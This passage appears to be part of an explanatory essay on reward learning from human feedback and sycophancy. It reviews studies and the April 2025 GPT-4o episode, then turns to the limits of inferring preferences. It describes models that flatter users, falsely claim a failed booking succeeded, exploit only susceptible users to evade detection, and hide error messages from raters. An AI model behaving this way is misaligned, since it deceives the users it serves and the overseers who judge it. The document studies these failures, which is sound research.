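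*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the style of answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common in a shopping test. These were empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to nearly 10% for weasel words.

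### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, replaced paid raters with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. They began with a version of Llama 3 that had already received safety training, had it talk to the simulated users, trained it on their reactions, and repeated the process. There were four settings, and they produced different kinds of harm:

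- In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the dangers.
- On political questions, it learned to agree even with extreme views.

These settings include both of the problems that the robot hand helps to separate. The users making a booking couldn't see the tool's error message, and would presumably have given a thumbs down if they had, so showing it to them would help. The users in the therapy-style conversations knew what they were hearing and liked it, and no extra display would obviously change that.

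The model rarely showed harmful behaviour at the start, except in the risky-advice setting, but it learned such behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Most real users would probably object to such behaviour, so the researchers varied the share of users in the therapy setting who rewarded it. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else. A model that does this with everyone averages −0.96 points per user (0.02 − 0.98), but a model that does it only with the 2% averages +0.02. The model loses no reward by behaving well with the other 98%, so their feedback doesn't discourage it from harming the 2%.

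It also makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety data during training, up to 75% of the total, improved scores on such tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from claiming false success but led it to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

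The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. They admit that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the risk always had a good experience. The results for the small minority depend less on how realistic the simulation was, since they require only that a few people react as the simulated users did.

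Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users. A policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users rate answers to their own messages, which reveal a good deal about them. The same is true of paid raters when they hold the conversations themselves, as they did for some of the data Anthropic collected.

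## Deployed assistants trained on user approval

ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on these ratings. The new version praised people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Williams and colleagues had already produced this kind of behaviour by training on simulated users, whereas OpenAI's ratings came from real ones. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

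### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

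Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. As an invented example, suppose the original rewards scored an accurate answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes raised the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The accurate answer would still lead by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but the flattering answer would lead by 0.2 after all three. Only a test of the combined model would reveal the problem.

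OpenAI tested the combined model in three ways. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers from users over the experts' vague unease.

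The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

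OpenAI was in a position to know what it had changed and how the tests had come out, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes together made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks the new thumbs reward "likely" amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports repeating the training without the thumbs reward to see whether the flattery goes away.

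The posts also describe the ratings differently. In the first, OpenAI says it routinely uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, and that this time it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it says this update added a reward based on these ratings. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of commentary on the episode, took the second post to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

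### Two readings of the episode

One reading is that the model hacked its reward. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so if the model raised its training score by flattering people, it violated an existing standard. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate answers instead of improving the answers.

On the other reading, the model learned what OpenAI taught it. Nothing suggests that users pressed the thumbs-up button by accident, and one of OpenAI's own aims is to give answers that users like. If the model gave users what they wanted, the mistake was OpenAI's, because it gave their approval too much weight and then overruled them.

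Some users disliked the update, and their feedback helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users complained that praise from a model that praises everything is worthless, and one wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others welcomed the validation and used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist. The people who complained after the release may not have been the ones who liked the update in the trial. Some users may also have enjoyed the flattery at first, then tired of it or changed their minds when they saw how the model treated everyone else.

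To decide between the readings, OpenAI would need to follow the same users and see whether they take back their approval when they learn that a flattering answer was wrong. If most do, the model was exploiting a mistake. If most stand by the rating, the result is hacking only by a standard other than the users' own. Repeating the training without the thumbs reward would show whether the ratings caused the flattery, but not whether the users were wrong to reward it.

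Neither post contains such data. Several experiments with other assistants come closer, because the researchers recorded both people's ratings of a flattering assistant and their judgement afterwards.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known of these experiments, three studies of interpersonal conflict with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault. The forum had decided that this person was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

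Afterwards they rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the people who got the flattering version differed from the others, on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
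| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the live conversations, they trusted the flattering assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattering advice.

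These differences overstate the effect of flattery alone, because the study compared it with disapproval. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers told one version of the assistant in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither version was supposed to work out who was right. Some participants were presumably in the right, and for them the flattering assistant gave the better advice. Participants may also have rated the critical assistant lower because it criticised them unfairly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

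Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral assistant by having a second model remove validating language from the first one's answers. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an additional experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering assistant didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The new results suggest that much of the earlier effect came from the critical assistant talking people out of their position.

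People still preferred flattery in a fairer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation to three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then choose which to keep talking to. The flattering assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

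A person who wants to feel understood isn't making a mistake by choosing an assistant that makes them feel that way. But a developer who treats thumbs-up ratings from such users as a measure of good advice would be rewarding the assistant for making them feel understood.

### When people notice

Some users approve of flattery because they don't recognise it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to the flattering assistant often called it "objective" or "fair", and those who talked to the critical one used such words about as often. Anyone who approved of the flattering assistant's answer because they thought it was impartial was mistaken.

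People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated how sycophantic several chatbots were, and the average ratings for the high- and low-sycophancy versions differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology. Sycophancy is harder to notice while doing other work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot on technical problems. They rated the two similarly for helpfulness and reliability, and tended to attribute differences between the answers to the task or to how they had phrased their questions. They did credit the less sycophantic chatbot with offering more alternative ideas and helping them improve more, so people don't always prefer sycophancy. But one participant rejected the chatbot's correct diagnosis, ignored its suggested fixes, and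 then rated it unreliable because they still believed the diagnosis was wrong, so training on that rating would have penalised a good answer.

Telling people about the flattery beforehand partly tests whether they would approve of it on reflection. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live conversations with 2,610 people, all using a flattering assistant. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

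The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the assistant's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their intention to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15. So some of the approval depended on people not knowing what the warnings told them, but most of it seems to have remained. The warnings had no clear effect on whether people thought they had been in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. The data are still consistent with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right.

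This is a weak form of reflection, though. A general warning doesn't tell a user that this particular advice was bad, and people readily assume it applies to somebody else. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues lowered their ratings much more, but they had learned that their own purchase was unsuitable.

### What happens over weeks

If people tire of flattery, an assistant trained on first impressions will disappoint them later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people over three weeks. Participants had four conversations a week with one of the three assistants, or none if they were in the control group. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do harm.

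Throughout the study, participants rated the flattering assistant as more helpful and more understanding than the other two. They increasingly felt that it understood them, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral assistant (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the assistant had come to seem almost as understanding as the people they knew. The difference is small, and satisfaction was not one of the main outcomes the researchers had planned to test, so the result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, ratings of the conversations would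 not reveal it, because people would have no reason to blame the assistant when a friend seemed less understanding than before.

The participants' continued approval over three weeks is some evidence for the second reading, that their preference is real. But nobody told them what they had lost because of the advice, so the study doesn't show whether they would still approve if they knew.

### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

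Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They used an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 rated conversations to flag those that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, or lead them to act against their values. Conversations most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. Users gave all three kinds of flagged conversation a thumbs-up more often than average.

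When the harm seemed to have happened already, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that didn't fit their values gave far fewer. Many of them had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they had regretted it instantly.

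This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks for the first reading, in which people approve until they find out that the assistant's help harmed them. The classifier often recognised the second group by their regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. The two groups were also different people in different situations, and each person rated a whole conversation without seeing what a less compliant assistant would have written. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Users who never discover a mistake can't correct their rating, so even feedback collected much later would miss some of the harm.

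Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would favour such answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit them and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of harmful ones, so the reward model didn't show the strong preference that the raw thumbs data would suggest. This is compatible with OpenAI's idea that its main reward had restrained sycophancy until user ratings diluted it, but the study tested a different company's models.

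### Leaderboards built on votes

Users' approval also decides how models rank in public. The operators of Chatbot Arena give each model a score by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes between pairs of unnamed models. In 2024 they introduced style control, which adds the answers' length and formatting to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (score A − score B) + c × (style A − style B)

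Here c is the effect of style on votes, which the operators estimate from the same data. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and 0.30 of that comes from its longer answers. Subtracting the 0.30 leaves a gap of 0.11, so A would win only about 53% of the time if both wrote in the same style.

This correction lowered the rankings of some small models that had placed surprisingly high, including GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, and raised those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold text. Like other corrections for length, this one may remove some real preference along with the bias. It also doesn't correct for anything the formula doesn't measure, which in the original version included flattery.

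The issue became a public dispute in April 2025, when Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on the leaderboard. Meta had entered what its announcement called an experimental chat version, which people could not download. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to voters, and they tightened their rules. When they added the version Meta had released, it ranked about thirtieth.

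Voters did prefer the experimental version, just as the trial users did like the GPT-4o update. The complaint against Meta was partly about disclosure, since readers thought the ranking described the released model. But many also thought it described general ability, and the gap between the two versions suggests how much a model can raise its ranking by suiting voters' tastes. Style might not explain the whole gap, since the versions may have differed in other ways.

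### Sycophancy in released models

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over sycophancy even if users liked the model in trials. Later studies still find a good deal of it, although they define it differently.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. For the other questions, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. This left a median of 885 answers per model to the 3,027 questions about everyday advice, so the figures exclude the many answers in which models took no clear side.

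Severe cases appear to be rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. The share of rated conversations that the classifier flagged as at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't tell whether it rose because the models had changed or because different people were using and rating Claude.

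Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then had people use it. They compared a default version, which had no special instructions, with three versions told to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree with the user whatever the facts. When users stated opinions about research on language processing, the default version agreed with them 71.7% of the time, the accuracy-first version 54.8% and the most agreeable version 89.5%. When a user repeatedly disputed the model's answers to factual questions, the default version ended up correct 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. Since both versions are the same model, the default one evidently gave up many correct answers that it could have kept.

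The researchers then assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 to get comments from one of them on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. The versions instructed to flatter earned no better ratings than the default. With about 50 people per version, each study may have been too small to detect a modest difference, or GPT-5.4-mini may already have been agreeable enough that more flattery didn't raise its ratings. The quality of the finished emails, as graded by another OpenAI model, did not differ significantly between versions. A developer who used instructions to make this model as accurate as possible would therefore lose user approval, and the quality of the emails would give users no reason to prefer the accurate version.

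## Can the bias be subtracted? Limits on inferring what people want

In the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini, people trusted the accurate version less than the default. A developer who wants accuracy could stop training on ratings like these. A less drastic proposal is to model how people err, then use that model to infer what they want from their choices.

In the percentage example, the flattering answer leads by 0.85. If the developer knows that raters' bias towards praise adds 1.35, subtracting that amount puts the blunt answer ahead by 0.5, and training on the corrected reward would favour it.

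The 1.35 is hard to find because the choices determine only the total. A gap of 0.85 could also reflect a real preference for encouragement with no bias, or a stronger preference of 1.2 that raters partly suppress because they think they should resist flattery. When debiasing a reward model, the developer decides which features should count. The more ambitious hope is to infer this from people's behaviour.

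Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a reward. RLHF is a simple case in which the behaviour is a rater's choice between two answers.

### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of the backflip experiment, asked how hard the inference would be with unlimited data and computing power. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he imagined having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and using it to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He thought researchers had made very little headway on this problem, and that it would be hard even for simple decisions in a toy world.

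The table removes every problem of prediction, because it shows which answer a rater would pick in any comparison, including those nobody has run. But it doesn't mark which of her choices are mistakes. A model that predicts her perfectly will predict that she picks the false answer about the price, and a system that copies the prediction will do exactly as well as she does. To do better, the system needs an error model that identifies some of her choices as mistakes. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it determines what the system should do differently from the person.

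Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model of people's errors. Developers train a model by comparing its predictions with people's choices, but the data don't identify which choices were mistakes. Two error models that predict the same choices therefore get the same score, even if they classify different choices as mistakes.

When Christiano wrote, most error models in use were simple, such as random noise around the best choice. He objected that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with some noise added. If those processes optimise anything, it is probably reproductive success, which is not what researchers are trying to infer. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. They are less likely to work when someone is choosing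 how to encourage a nervous learner.

### Many wants, one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They describe a person in two parts. The reward, R, is what she wants. The planner, p, is her way of pursuing it, including her skills, false beliefs and biases. Together they produce her behaviour, π:

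p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward. The planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is enough to prove this.

Consider a rater who always picks the longer of two answers. At least four explanations fit her choices perfectly:

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What would serve her |
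|---|---|---|
| Length | Picks what she wants | The longest answer |
| Accuracy | Takes length as a sign of accuracy | The most accurate answer, whatever its length |
| Nothing | Follows a habit | Any answer |
| Brevity | Reliably picks the opposite of what she wants | The shortest answer |

Recording more of these choices doesn't help, because every explanation predicts that she will pick the longer answer again. This ambiguity matters more than the Bradley-Terry model's lack of a natural zero, because the explanations imply different best answers, while the missing zero never changes which answer ranks highest.

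A wrong guess about what she wants can turn out worse than choosing at random. Suppose an answer of the right length is worth 1 to her and one of the wrong length is worth −1. An assistant that always writes long answers falls short of the best result by 2 if she wants short ones. One that picks the length by coin toss falls short by 1 on average, whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind. If an assistant knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which it falls at least half as far short of the best result as the worst policy could.

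### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this approach would work for inferring what people want, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Every explanation has to generate the rater's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three of the four explanations come close to that minimum. The habit explanation is the program for her behaviour plus a reward of zero. The explanation in which she gets what she wants defines the reward as 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The perverse explanation only adds two minus signs to this one, so that she wants the opposite of what she does and always acts against her wants.

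An explanation that most people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify what accuracy is, and how strongly and when length affects the rater's beliefs about it. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

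This part of the argument is not a proof. Nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation, and the length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. But in any language that can express simple operations briefly, such as negating a reward, an explanation with the opposite reward is almost as short as the true one. If the rater wants accurate answers and treats length as a sign of accuracy, the opposite explanation is that she wants inaccurate answers, still treats length as a sign of accuracy, and always picks the answer she thinks is worse. Choosing the simpler explanation is therefore not a reliable way to find the true one.

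To rule out such explanations, a developer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or how well they pursue it. Observation alone can't establish such an assumption, even if it is sensible. For example, assuming that people usually choose what they think is better rules out a rater who always chooses against her wishes. Another normative assumption is that the rater doesn't value length for its own sake.

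### When the error model is wrong

The Bradley-Terry formula already contains a normative assumption that people are noisily rational, meaning that they sometimes choose the worse answer but choose the better one more often. This leaves no room for systematic mistakes. If a rater picks the longer answer nine times out of ten, the formula can only give length a high reward. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, made the same point in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. To treat a repeated mistake as noise, such a model would have to assume that chance produced the same error every time, so it treats the mistake as something the person wanted.

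Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), give several examples of how inferring what people want can go wrong. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes she knew might infer that she wanted a walk. Likewise, if a rater approves a false answer without realising it is false, a model that assumes she knew will infer that she doesn't mind falsehoods.

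Another example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on her behaviour. The first assumed she was optimal apart from random noise, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, that probability returned roughly to where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole episode to noise. The second model allowed for her giving too much weight to the near future, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

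Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what someone wants. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100, a model that represents her as enjoying boring work will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that, in practice, capturing the goal should also help a model predict how she goes about the work. But they note that similar expectations had failed in language modeling, where models that ignored grammatical structure had outperformed models built around it.

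*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no error model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. Even in the percentage example, where the error in the reward is no larger than the error in the model, it can reverse the result. If praise accounts for only 0.75 of the raters' preference, a developer who subtracts 1.35 will put the blunt answer ahead by 0.5 when the flattering one should lead by 0.1.

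A bias can even help a developer infer what someone wants, if the developer knows the bias exactly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the developer can't infer her preference from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more.

### Learning the biases from behaviour

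In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They used simulated agents that moved around small grids towards squares with different rewards. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time. Each type also had a version that made random errors, which brought the total to 12 kinds of agent. The planner was a neural network that took a grid and a reward and produced moves.

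Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. One method also had the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, so it could learn an agent's biases there and use them to infer the other 1,000 rewards. Another had no known rewards. It assumed that agents were close to optimal, and started from a network trained to plan optimally before adjusting the planner and the rewards together. To score each method, the researchers planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much true reward this earned:

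| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases where rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. The last row illustrates the theorem, because the rewards inferred without a starting assumption were about as useful as random ones. Yet the method without a starting assumption was the best at predicting behaviour. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of moves correctly on grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64% for the same method with the optimal start. Its result of 2.6% was identical for all 12 agents, which suggests that the planner had learned to make the predictions by itself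 and the inferred rewards contained no information about what the agent wanted. In the rater's case, this would match the explanation that she wants nothing and follows a habit.

The neural network itself worsened the results because it could only approximate good planning. Replacing it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour raised the result for the optimal agent from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner also did well for most of the biased agents when they made no random errors, but with random errors, its results fell to as little as 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that developers would need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

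Shah and colleagues tested no real people, but a developer could try something similar with raters by having them compare answers to questions whose correct answers are known. If the longer of two equally accurate answers wins 69% of the time, length adds 0.8 to the reward, and the developer could subtract 0.8 when the same raters judge essays. The subtraction assumes that raters want only accuracy on the test questions and that length affects them in the same way on essays. Shah and colleagues call their own version of the second assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

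### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons without bias can still go wrong if she can't see everything that matters, as with the robot hand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns in such cases. In its model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Standard RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to her.

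One of their scenarios has an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. To see how this works, suppose that the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 6 and skipping the step is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible, and −6 if the agent hides it, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. (These numbers are invented.) When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the step, so an empty log looks to her like −0.6. The averages are then:

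| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the step | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her ratings would teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better to the rater than the best policy would and leads her to overestimate its results by more. A rater suspicious enough to think a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely would prevent this, because an empty log would look worse to her than a visible error.

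But suspicion can cause a second failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating its work. Suppose a successful installation normally prints no message. A suspicious rater will assume the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy RLHF leads to that isn't truly the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

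A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them, but would not always have enough information to do so. In the first scenario, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the rater's approval reveals only an average of the two cases' values, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent was hiding errors, her rating of 6 fits a value of 6 in both cases, but it also fits a value of 5 for success with errors visible and 15 for success with errors hidden (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6). A system that inferred the second pair of values would hide errors, even though it had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

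In simulations of four cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the right action in three. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings would be ambiguous in that case too. The raters were simulated, so the researchers knew their beliefs exactly.

Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's conclusion, but the proof applies only when exact knowledge of the beliefs would leave no ambiguity, and it assumes the rest of the model of the rater is correct. The guarantee also weakens as the ratings come closer to being ambiguous.

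### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system. The target reward is the sum, over all features, of each feature's true strength multiplied by its value to the rater. Her rating is the same sum, calculated with the strengths she believes the features have.

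Suppose a rater gives a valid program a score of 3 without noticing that it has a security flaw. We can infer from her rating that she values validity at 3, but not how she values flaws. The rating would fit even a reward that favours them. She then notices a security flaw in another valid program and gives it −2. A flaw must therefore be worth −5 to her, so the first program's true value is 3 − 5, or −2. Her first mistake does no harm if the developer knows that she missed the flaw.

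The method recovers the target if the developer knows which features matter to the rater, how strongly each is actually present, and how strongly she believes it is present. Her beliefs must also vary enough across the examples to determine how much she values each feature. Mathematically, it is enough that the true feature list of any possible output is a weighted sum of the feature lists she believed the examples had.

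The rater who always picks the longer answer may fail this last condition. If she always believes that the longer answer is also more accurate, even a developer who knows this can't tell from her choices how much she values length and how much she values accuracy. The developer would also need examples where she thinks the shorter answer is more accurate, perhaps because it comes with a fact-check. If she then picks the shorter answer, accuracy matters more to her than length.

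Developers are unlikely to know a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can also work under two conditions. It must be able to represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can, and the ratings must still leave no ambiguity. Broadening the model makes the first condition easier to meet but can leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI systems, but present this as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

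Their approach still needs the normative assumption that a rater's score is the sum of the features she believes are present, weighted by how much she values each. This excludes raters who choose against their own wishes. It also means the method corrects for false beliefs but not for tastes. If a rater has done the arithmetic and still prefers the flattering answer about the price, the model will count encouragement among her values.

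### Corrections, reasons and shared judgement

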